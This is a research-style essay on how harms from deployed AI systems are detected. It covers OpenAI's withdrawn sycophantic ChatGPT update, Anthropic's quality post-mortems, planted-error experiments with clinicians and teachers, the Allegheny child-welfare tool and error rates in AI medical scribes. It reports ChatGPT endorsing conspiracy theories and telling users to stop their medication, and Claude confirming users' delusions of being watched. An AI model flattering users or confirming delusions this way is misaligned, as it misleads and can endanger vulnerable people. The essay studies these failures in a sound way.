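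Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one. It might label a correct answer "overconfidence" because it didn't hedge. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic advises researchers to use clusters to learn what kinds of problem occur, and classifiers with fixed categories to estimate how common they are. The main rates in *Who's in Charge?* come from fixed ratings, as Anthropic advises. Its finding that Claude agreed with users' false beliefs more often than it invented false beliefs is weaker, because it is based on cluster descriptions.

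A larger gap is workplace use, because none of these published studies includes Anthropic's business plans or its API, the connection through which other companies build Claude into their products. A council that buys an AI scribe will probably buy it from one of those companies. Practitioners therefore appear in the published research only if they use a personal account for work. Anthropic runs safety checks on some API traffic, but it excludes certain customers whose contracts forbid it to retain their data. The automated interview tool that Anthropic built to complement its log analysis is also unavailable to business and API customers.

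The scribe's vendor may hold the missing logs and could analyse them in the same way if its contracts allow. If a hospital runs a downloadable model on its own computers, there may be no central log, and the developer receives no usage data unless the hospital chooses to send it.

### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what the company knew at each stage.

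Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests on the new version, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who received it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' vague concerns and released the new version.

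The A/B test results were not fully independent of the model's training. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI later judged that this had probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test used the same kind of rating. If people tend to approve of flattery, a test that relies on their approval will not expose it, however large the test is.

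The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) reports that people posted examples online of ChatGPT endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging users to stop taking their medication. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

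It is hard to say what led OpenAI to respond within three days of the update going public. Dai and colleagues attribute the response to the volume of public complaints. OpenAI refers to "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", which could include complaints, telemetry or both. The company's worse failure came before the release, when it gave too little weight to a warning from people who had used the model at length. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on such judgements, even when the A/B results look good.

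The testers were OpenAI staff and the people posting were ordinary users, so this was not practitioner-led research. The problem was also easy for the public to find because, as Dai and colleagues point out, sycophancy seemed to affect everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. They also imagine a medical scribe that makes mistakes when a patient has to take medicines on a schedule. Few people would post about those mistakes, and most users would never see them.

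### Faults that the tests did not reproduce

Anthropic has published two comparable accounts. In September 2025 it traced complaints about Claude's answers to three bugs. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company's admission that "the evaluations we ran simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". Anthropic added that its privacy practices had made the investigation harder. Its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), records that it had found the causes by 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September.

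The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concerns its tool for programmers in March and April 2026. Again there were three causes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much Claude reasoned by default. Users complained that it seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made Claude discard its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive until a fix on 10 April.
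- On 16 April, it told Claude to write less. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality, but a broader set of tests later showed a drop of 3% on one measure, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague decline that was hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. At first, neither the company's tests nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the faults. The second bug had passed human and automated code reviews, and an unrelated internal experiment helped hide it. Anthropic thanked users who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples, calling them "the ones who ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems".

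The users who noticed these faults could not have found the causes themselves. To trace the third fault, the company's engineers removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and reran the tests, which requires access that no customer has. A social work team that found invented sentences in its notes would likewise depend on its vendor to learn whether an update had caused them.

Post-mortems are also a biased sample. Companies tend to write them about failures that customers have already noticed, and seldom publish accounts of faults that central monitoring caught before anyone complained. Three post-mortems are enough to show that central metrics can miss widespread problems, but not how often they do. Slower or more forgetful programming help also differs greatly from harm to a patient or a child.

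### From reports of delusions to prevalence estimates

Chatbot-linked delusions came to public attention through individual cases before OpenAI published any estimate of their scale. *Who's in Charge?* cites a 2025 paper by Østergaard and colleagues that linked long conversations with AI to delusional beliefs and later real-world harm. There was also a lawsuit about suicide before OpenAI's figures appeared. According to the Australian Psychological Society, the parents of an American high school student sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had guided their son to take his own life.

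In its May 2025 account of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI acknowledged that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. It was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 that summer, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. It also estimates that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a group that overlaps with the first. At the same time, OpenAI added emergencies other than suicide and self-harm to its standard safety tests for future models.

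The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that individual cases helped prompt OpenAI to take up the subject. The company says that it focused on psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and that the clinicians it consulted agreed with the choice.

A relative or clinician can supply what a transcript leaves out, such as what the person was like before the conversations and whether they later stopped sleeping or lost a job. But a handful of cases cannot show how many other people are affected. They also cannot easily show whether the illness or the chatbot use came first, since someone who is already becoming ill may turn to a chatbot for that reason.

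OpenAI's estimate counts people who show signs of an emergency, including those who would have become ill without ChatGPT. To find out how many the chatbot had made worse, researchers would need a comparison, for instance with similar people who did not use it. Unlike a clinic, OpenAI could change the model for everyone at once. It estimated that its latest update had cut the share of responses that fell short of its own standard by 65% in difficult mental health conversations. Applying that standard involved some judgement, as the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

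The study of Claude also described a group of conversations in which users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were watching them. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED", and the users' suspicions grew over dozens of exchanges. The researchers already knew to look for this behavior, although Clio's clustering was designed to find unexpected patterns. Their rating guide listed confirming a delusion about a government plot as an example of severe potential harm.

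## Experiments on whether practitioners notice AI errors

Field research can find a harm only if somebody at the workplace notices it, a step represented by s in the detection formula. To estimate s, researchers usually plant errors in an AI system's output and count how many the practitioners correct. The results vary widely. Doctors in some experiments failed to correct most of the planted errors, while child-protection workers in Pennsylvania continued to identify high-risk families when a software fault gave them scores that were too low.

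### Errors planted in doctors' work

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, to 20 primary-care doctors at 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors could edit any draft before sending it. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one addressed the errors in all four.

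Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, according to Epocrates' summary of the paper. But 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors (65% to 75%) failed to fix the error in each draft, so many must have changed something else and left the error in. A vendor that took edits as a sign of careful review would have counted those replies as reviewed. A satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem either, since 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

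A noticing rate of one in three is close to the 30% assumed earlier for ordinary work, but it is a rough figure that depends heavily on which four errors the researchers chose. It could be too low, because a doctor who spotted an error and let it pass would count as having missed it, and because doctors in a simulation have no memory of the patient to help them. It could also be too high, because more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, and people are worse at finding things that turn up less often. The study didn't measure how many mistakes the same doctors would have made in replies they wrote themselves.

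Doctors who have been taught about AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, by then an older OpenAI model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Since their other three recommendations were sound, their scores on the faulty cases presumably fell by about twice that much. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have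 helped.

An older experiment tested whether clinicians would notice a fault in an AI model when the evidence was on the screen. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US hospital clinicians to judge why patients had acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. When they saw predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, their accuracy fell by 11.3 points. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. These highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. With the explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small difference between the two drops could have been due to chance.

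Today's systems explain their outputs in fluent sentences instead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the concern that this confident language makes people defer to AI more, but found no study that tested this directly.

The same review reports the steepest drop in accuracy in any of these experiments. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers made up the suggestions, however, and a real product that was wrong 12 times in 40 would probably not keep its users' trust for long.

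### Seeing an error and correcting it

All of these experiments count corrections or final answers, but a person can notice an error without correcting it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score. They told some teachers that an AI had assigned the score and others that a person had. They also varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, then measured how unfair it remained after the teacher revised it.

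Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. When a score was too harsh, teachers left part of the error uncorrected even if they thought a colleague had made it. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that the remaining error was 22% larger when the score was labelled as coming from an AI.

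The work and the score were identical under both labels, so the AI label must have changed either how closely the teachers looked or how much they trusted their own judgment. The experiment cannot separate the two. The difference matters for field research because interviews could uncover doubts that teachers had kept to themselves, but not errors they missed because they never looked.

Effort also affects how many errors people correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and when they had a favourable view of AI. An AI scribe that made users retype a whole paragraph to fix one sentence might therefore receive fewer corrections, even if users noticed just as many errors.

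### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

A software fault introduced errors into the work of a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which nobody could ethically have done on purpose. The hotline's workers decide whether to send an investigator to a reported family. In August 2016, the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or reported again. The worker sees a single score from 1 to 20, the highest for any child in the case. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

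De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that some of the tool's queries of family records wrongly returned zero, as if the family had no history of that kind. The fault was discovered some time after the tool went live, and the county disclosed it. To measure its effects, the researchers recalculated the scores from the records and compared each with the score the worker had seen. Most were equal or close, but some differed enough to change whether the investigation was "mandatory". The final data set covered 11,802 reports in which the worker was free to decide.

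Workers' decisions followed the correct score more closely than the one on their screens. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent investigators to nearly 60% of the families whose score should have been higher and to about 30% of the rest. Families who should have been labeled "mandatory" were about as likely to be investigated whatever score the worker saw, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low. Later outcomes also supported the workers' choices. In the same 11-to-15 range, more than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

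They were less good at discounting overstated risk, which can also harm families by leading to unnecessary investigations. When the displayed score was too high, they ordered investigations about as often as when it was correct, except in the highest band. When the tool wrongly labelled an investigation "mandatory", they ordered one 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all cases with that label.

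The workers had information that the model lacked. They knew what the caller had said and could read the correct history in the county's records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well, but they cannot tell from their data.

The study may overstate how well workers noticed errors. Some recalculated scores differed from the originals because the file had changed since the call, for example when a different adult turned out to be the suspected perpetrator. If an investigation adds details that raise the recalculated score, it will look as if the worker recognized that the original score was too low, even though the higher score resulted from the investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that such changes affected scores much less than the faulty queries did.

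### Overriding a score without spotting the fault

The workers may not have known that the tool was broken. Suppose a worker saw a score of 6, found three earlier reports about the family in the records and ordered an investigation. The worker could reasonably conclude that the tool gives little weight to earlier reports. The tool displayed neither its inputs nor its reasons, so the worker could not have seen on the screen that it had counted zero reports instead of three.

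De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have caught the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they had not caught it. They add that displaying the inputs could instead have made workers less likely to catch it, because those who trusted the inputs might have stopped opening the original records.

A hotline worker who overrides a bad score protects one family. To protect the others, someone has to recognise that the tool is faulty, which requires comparing cases, and hotline workers decide them one at a time. The county's central data included the overrides, so an analyst who compared them with the tool's inputs might have noticed that workers disagreed with it unusually often when certain fields were zero. But someone would have had to think of running that comparison, and the pattern would have been evidence of a fault only if the workers had good information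 of their own.

The research on racial disparities raises the same question about what workers recognised. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) examined the Allegheny tool. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the study found that decisions based on the tool's predictions alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding erroneous predictions. De-Arteaga and colleagues, by contrast, found that introducing the tool made little difference to racial disparities in who was investigated.

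These findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with the tool on its own, while De-Arteaga and colleagues compared workers before and after they had it. Workers could have kept disparities near their old level by rejecting the tool's more unequal recommendations. They could also have done so without thinking about race, by judging each family on what they knew. Decision records do not show which happened, though interviews with the workers can help.

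*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in another county. The trial followed 4,681 cases handled by teams of about five people, who met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. The teams could consult the tool's score for a randomly chosen set of families. Hospital admissions of children for injuries were 21% lower in that group, although the teams investigated no more families overall. When the score was available, teams investigated fewer of the Black children whose predicted risk was low. Without it, they investigated these children at high rates. This result is tentative because Black children made up 4% of the sample.

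Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score also did better than the score alone would have. The teams' notes suggest that it directed their attention to things it did not cover, such as recent changes in a family. This is good evidence that practitioners can use an imperfect tool well. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial cannot show whether the teams would have noticed any.

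### Bias that shows only in comparisons

Even a fully attentive practitioner can miss a bias, because each output looks reasonable on its own. Researchers can expose such a bias with a paired test, like the one Rickman ran on care records. A language model rewrote each note with the other gender. Rickman removed notes that would not make sense after the change, such as those that mentioned domestic violence, and pairs whose sentences did not match in number and length.

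Google's Gemma wrote that an 84-year-old man living alone had a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". For the female version of the same case, it wrote: "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." A social worker would see only one of these summaries. If the client were a woman, the social worker might notice that the summary left out her poor mobility and add it, but would have no reason to connect the omission with her gender.

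Omissions are also harder to notice than inventions, because a practitioner who knows the client can recognise an invented diagnosis as wrong but expects a summary to leave some things out. Rickman searched the summaries from all the models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in about 1.6 million checks where a model had added a diagnosis that was not in the notes. The differences between men and women therefore came mainly from what Gemma left out or played down.

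Central monitoring can also go wrong if its measuring tool is biased. Rickman tried three programs that rate how positive or negative a text is, and dropped one because it gave significantly different ratings to the male and female versions of the original notes, before any model had summarised them. A vendor that used such a program without this check could have mistaken the program's bias for bias in its product, or missed a real bias in the product. The study is limited because the notes were under 500 words and the models were small.

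The non-profit Common Sense Media ran a similar test on AI tools for teachers in 2025. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that researchers asked tools from Google and MagicSchool for a plan to help a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They made the same request 50 times with names common among white Americans and 50 times with names common among Black Americans, half male and half female. Google's Gemini recommended calm, "non-escalating" responses to aggression for "Annie" and "immediate" ones for "Lakeesha". Its plan for "Kareem" included defining expectations and teaching replacement behaviours, but did not mention how to respond to aggression.

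In *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025), Robbie Torney, who runs the organisation's AI programmes, says he read the plans for Black-coded names one at a time and thought, "oh, these model outputs are pretty good". He says he saw the differences only when he compared the two whole groups. A teacher who asks for a plan for Lakeesha does not see the plan Annie would have received, so she cannot make that comparison.

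A suspicious teacher who tried both names would still learn little, because these tools give different answers to the same request. Suppose a tool recommends de-escalation in 60% of plans for white-coded names and 40% of plans for Black-coded ones. A teacher who ran the request once with each name would see de-escalation recommended only for the white-coded name 36% of the time, only for the Black-coded name 16% of the time, and for both or neither 48% of the time.

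Both companies said they could not reproduce the findings. This is only weak evidence against the findings, because with 50 plans per group, a gap as large as the one in this example would pass the usual statistical test only about half the time. Three plans chosen as examples do not prove much, because any two plans differ somewhat by chance. The case for bias depends on the pattern across all 100 requests to each tool. Google turned off the shortcut that suggested such requests while it did more testing, and MagicSchool pointed out that it tells teachers not to enter pupils' names. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers not to use such tools for behaviour plans.

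### Why the results conflict

One explanation is that many experiments don't test experts on their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares thirteen studies, of which nine found that people relied too much on AI and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the result. The four that found no over-reliance all tested experts on tasks from their own work. The other studies that did this found over-reliance, but the effects were much weaker. The survey concludes that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's output.

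That cannot be the whole explanation, because the doctors who answered patients' messages and the radiologists who read mammograms were also experts doing familiar tasks, and they missed many errors. They knew that no patient would be harmed, which may have made them less careful than usual, but that seems unlikely to account for a miss rate of two-thirds.

The role of the AI's output in the task probably explains more. On the Allegheny hotline, the score was one piece of information among several, and a worker who ignored it would not have been affected by its errors. An AI-drafted reply is sent as written unless the doctor changes it, and to catch an error the doctor has to compare the draft with the patient's record. People defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The Allegheny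 result is also a poor guide to whether practitioners notice AI errors, because the workers' good decisions show that they used other information, not that they noticed errors in the score.

An AI scribe falls in between. The practitioner was in the room and knows what people said, but the draft becomes the official note if nobody edits it. A social worker who reviews the draft straight after the visit is better placed to notice errors than one who reviews five drafts on a Friday afternoon, and far better placed than one who reads an AI summary of ten years of other people's notes.

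It is less clear whether some kinds of judgement are more vulnerable than others. The survey suggests that people over-rely on tools for forecasts because forecasting is difficult. De-Arteaga and colleagues, reviewing older research, link forecasts to the opposite problem, in which people stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes. In their own study, workers given a forecast neither followed it blindly nor ignored it.

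Expertise helps practitioners notice errors, as the mammogram results show, and junior staff and non-specialists accept wrong advice more often. For a team studying its own AI system, s may therefore fall over time as new staff replace people who learned the job without AI. The evidence on workload is the thinnest. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research which found that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance, but none of the experiments with planted errors described here varied practitioners' workload. The faulty advice misled the doctors in Pakistan even though they had over 12 minutes per case, more than many doctors have with a patient.

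Because noticing rates vary so much, a team would do better to measure its own than to rely on one from another study. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI scores for teaching videos, twelve experts in Taiwan rated 12 videos without AI, then rated them again while seeing the AI's scores. The researchers had altered some of those scores by at least two points and warned the experts only that the AI could be wrong. They left 80 scores unaltered for comparison, so that they would not mistake someone who changed every score for someone who noticed errors. A social work team could copy this design using practice recordings and drafts that contain known errors, which would put no client at risk.

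## Error reports from clinicians, compared with audits

A practitioner who notices an AI error may still not report it. AI scribes in medicine are a good case for studying the reporting rate, r, because one hospital system has collected doctors' comments on real drafts, and other researchers have checked samples of notes whether or not anyone complained. These studies counted errors in drafts, but none followed patients to see whether the errors harmed them.

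### Comments from 55 doctors

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the comments that doctors at a large US hospital system typed into the feedback box of Abridge, a commercial AI scribe. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used Abridge in 50,123 encounters with patients. Fifty-five of them wrote all 467 comments, which covered 0.93% of encounters.

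The box accepted any kind of feedback, so the researchers first had to separate safety problems from other comments. Like Clio, their software grouped similar comments. The researchers read the groups and discarded those that held mainly praise, one-word comments such as "comprehensive", or fragments such as "Hi". That removed 77 comments and left 390, which they grouped again. The first pass also left 148 comments, nearly a third of the total, in no group, although these clearly described safety problems. A hospital that read only summaries of the groups would have missed them.

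The largest final group, 72 of the 390 comments (18.5%), concerned medication. Doctors reported misspelled drug names, wrong doses and vague instructions for tapering a drug. Another 59 comments described discussions that the scribe had left out or recorded badly, such as those about the risks and benefits of an operation, and 37 described confusion over who had said what or who was in the room. The safety filter was coarse, though, and about a quarter of the 390 were mainly about wording, patients' names or the layout of the note.

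The second-largest group, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine. It included complaints that the scribe had omitted symptoms of sleep disorders or the phone number of the sleep centre. Dai and colleagues think the group mostly reflects one sleep specialist who commented a great deal, rather than the scribe being unusually bad at sleep medicine. When they kept no more than ten comments per doctor, a smaller sleep group still appeared.

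The evidence from that attempt also depends on few people. Only five doctors wrote more than ten comments, yet limiting each doctor to ten cut the total from 390 to 101, so those five must have written about 340 of the 390 comments, or 87%. With data like these, a test for overrepresented groups could easily flag sleep patients because of one doctor's habits.

The hospital system also sent an open-ended survey to everyone who used a scribe from any vendor. It drew 428 responses from 279 doctors, of whom 50 used Abridge. Some said that the scribe made fewer mistakes than they did when typing and listening at once. Others described invented diagnoses and examination findings, wrong immunisation records, and confusion when several people attended a visit. The survey reached five times as many doctors as the comment box, but they answered from general experience, so nobody could check their answers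 against particular recordings. Dai and colleagues point out that doctors who submit no feedback may still have safety concerns, because they can correct errors without reporting them.

### Checking notes that nobody complained about

One way around this silence is to ask doctors about a sample of their notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes one such study at the University of California, Davis, where 31 doctors volunteered to try an AI scribe in July and August 2024. The doctors assessed 356 of their 7,545 AI-drafted notes, usually on the day of the visit. For each draft, they said whether the AI had misused something from the conversation, left something out, invented something or shown bias. They then rated how dangerous each error would be if nobody corrected it, from 0 to 5. The form took a median of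 38 seconds to complete.

Omissions were the most common problem, in 18% of drafts, followed by invented information in 11.5%. About a third of drafts (114) had at least one error that the doctor rated above 0. In 19 drafts (5.3%), an error could have caused serious harm. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed.

The doctors were supposed to assess most of their notes on two days, good or bad, so this is a fairer sample than voluntary comments. But most assessed fewer than the 20 notes requested, and they could report only the errors they noticed. They found possible bias in only four drafts, but that count is weak evidence of how biased the scribe was because they had no paired drafts to compare.

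*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to look for errors instead. Fox, the lead author, works for Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The study used none of Composo's products, and the team published its prompts and findings. The team ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. The consultations were recorded with actors, simulated or written for the purpose, rather than live. Two scribes received replayed audio and the third received transcripts. One product produced two versions of each note, so there were 565 notes in all.

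A language model searched each note twelve times, usually for one kind of error at a time, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Two models from different companies then compared each of these with the transcript and were told to reject it if they had any defensible reason to. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, many of them duplicates, in 177 notes (31.3%). Some were serious. Two products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, and one note halved a dose of paracetamol. Another note called a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy, where the patient's name was inaudible.

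The scribes had no access to patient records, so some of these errors might not occur in a clinic that supplies the patient's name and sex. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a failure to 24.8%.

The standard of review made a much larger difference. The team took 115 of the notes and told one of the strict reviewer models to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even a minor or arguable one. The share of notes with at least one failure rose from 28% to 97%, with the same model, notes and transcripts. Even under the strict instruction, one company's model flagged 28% of notes and the other's flagged 55%. NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but without a common standard, two suppliers could honestly quote very different figures for equally good products.

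Two doctors, one of them an author, judged a sample of the findings without knowing which ones the models had accepted. They upheld 32 of the 33 accepted findings and all 13 of the rejected ones, so their judgments did not settle which standard was right. The strict reviewers may have rejected many real errors, or doctors may tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error.

Neither study checked notes that doctors had written themselves, so we can't tell from these rates whether AI scribes make notes worse. In one vendor's evaluation, cited by Fox and colleagues, reviewers found invented information in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' own notes on the same encounters.

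### Why the figures do not give a reporting rate

The 390 comments that remained after Dai and colleagues applied their safety filter amount to about 0.8% of encounters, while Fox and colleagues found failures in about 31% of notes. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests that doctors report about one error in 40, though the result depends on which errors are counted.

| Errors counted | Share of notes | Comments as a share of those notes |
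|---|---|---|
| Serious, in the doctors' own judgement (Taylor and colleagues) | 5.3% | 15% |
| Any rated above 0 by the doctors (Taylor and colleagues) | 32% | 2.4% |
| Any that survived strict review (Fox and colleagues) | 31.3% | 2.5% |
| Any that survived lenient review (Fox and colleagues) | 97% | 0.8% |

The percentages in the last column are not reporting rates. Fox and colleagues do not name the products they tested, so Abridge may not be among them. Abridge's users were treating real patients, often in specialties that the replayed consultations did not cover. The comments also include complaints about layout that a strict audit might ignore, and the first row compares comments of every kind with serious errors only.

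Even if all of this matched, the division would give s × r, not r, because an audit also counts errors the doctor never noticed. If s × r were 2.5%, the reporting rate r would be about 8% if doctors noticed 30% of errors and about 3% if they noticed 80%.

Even so, clinicians probably did not report most of the errors in Abridge's drafts, just as most ordinary hospital incidents go unreported. For their comments to be close to complete, those drafts would need to contain errors about 40 times less often than the drafts assessed at Davis, which is hard to believe.

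To measure the reporting rate properly, researchers would have to take all their evidence from one product in one workplace. The hospital would keep the recording, the draft and the signed note from a random sample of encounters. Reviewers would use a written standard to list the errors in each draft, without knowing which encounters had drawn comments. The signed note would show which errors the doctor had corrected. Researchers could interview the doctor briefly that day to find errors the doctor had noticed but left, provided doctors did not know in advance which encounters would be chosen. The researchers would then check whether each error the doctor had noticed appeared in the comment box, the hospital's incident reports or the vendor's support tickets.

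If doctors comment on 0.8% of encounters, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about eight with a comment. It would be more efficient to review every encounter with a comment and a random sample of the rest, then weight each group by its share of all encounters. Fox and colleagues call for part of this work, a study of which errors doctors catch before they sign.

### What a few reports can achieve

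Clinicians' error reports are more useful for starting an investigation than for measuring an error rate. Hyperscribe, a scribe made by the US company Canvas Medical, turns a conversation into structured entries in the patient's record, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to 107 comments that Hyperscribe users left between September and December 2025. Several of the paper's authors work for Canvas.

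One doctor reported that a history was nearly perfect, except that it attributed a father's psychiatric problems to his daughter, the patient. Hyperscribe can store its output at every stage, and the vendor's engineers traced the error to the step where a model turns the transcript into instructions for the record. The model's prompt was vague about who was speaking. The engineers rewrote the prompt and switched to speech recognition that was better at telling voices apart, and complaints of this kind fell to two.

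The most common complaint, in 42 comments, was that Hyperscribe had failed to produce an entry or left it incomplete. Many of these concerned treatment plans, which one doctor said had shrunk to a single sentence. Canvas changed how the system detects instructions and let users customise its output, and complaints about thin plans nearly stopped after a release in November.

Another 22 comments were about controlling the recording. For example, users could not stop a paused session without resuming it first, so Canvas redesigned the buttons. The company's main quality tests could not have revealed this problem because they assessed finished notes, not the recording controls. Twenty clinicians had spent 919 hours on the detailed scoring guides for those tests, which covered 823 cases.

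Over the three months, the share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%, and the share that were positive rose from 14% to 45%. Shah and colleagues treat this as evidence that the fixes worked. The change is suggestive, but they do not say how many encounters the comments came from, so readers cannot tell whether errors became rarer. Dissatisfied users may also have stopped commenting. In the company's tests, the largest improvement came with newer underlying models, which may also explain some of the change in the comments.

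A vendor should investigate the worst faults after a single report. One such fault is "cross-patient data contamination", in which one patient's information ends up in another's record. The paper gives this as an example of a problem that needs a long investigation.

### Edits as a record of errors

Doctors correct drafts whether or not they report the errors, so their edits could be a fuller record than their comments. Oxford University Hospitals, an NHS trust, asked staff to log their corrections while testing four scribes from July to November 2025. The trust published the results in February 2026 with TheHill, its digital innovation team, in *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) in Acute Services: An Evaluation*. HTN's *Oxford University Hospitals shares evaluation of ambient voice pilots* (2026), which quotes the evaluation at length, reports that 37.3% of logged drafts needed editing for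 accuracy. Across 398 uses, staff made 126 edits to clinical information, 43 to spelling or grammar, and 24 to remove "hallucinations", or invented material. The hallucinations included advice that nobody had given, growth measurements for a child, and a person who had not been in the room. The more serious ones were most common in complicated settings with several people talking.

The trust's announcement, *Successful AVT pilot at OUH shows promising results for staff and patients* (2026), says the scribes produced "consistently accurate clinical records with only minor edits needed" and does not mention invented content. Users did rate the records well overall, agreeing that they were accurate for 81.5% of logged encounters, according to Digital Health's *NHS pilot of AI scripting tech reduced admin time* (2026).

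In a survey after the pilot, 44.4% of users said they had come across at least one invention, whereas about 6% of logged uses involved one. Both figures could be accurate, because a person's chance of coming across an invention grows with use. At 6% per use, a person would need about ten uses to have a 44% chance, but the 136 participants averaged only about three logged uses each. Staff may have logged only some of their uses, or those who had come across an invention may have been more likely to answer the survey.

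A vendor could collect doctors' edits automatically and spare staff the logging. The simplest measure is how much of each draft the doctor changes. At Davis, the vendor calculated that doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of drafts untouched. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

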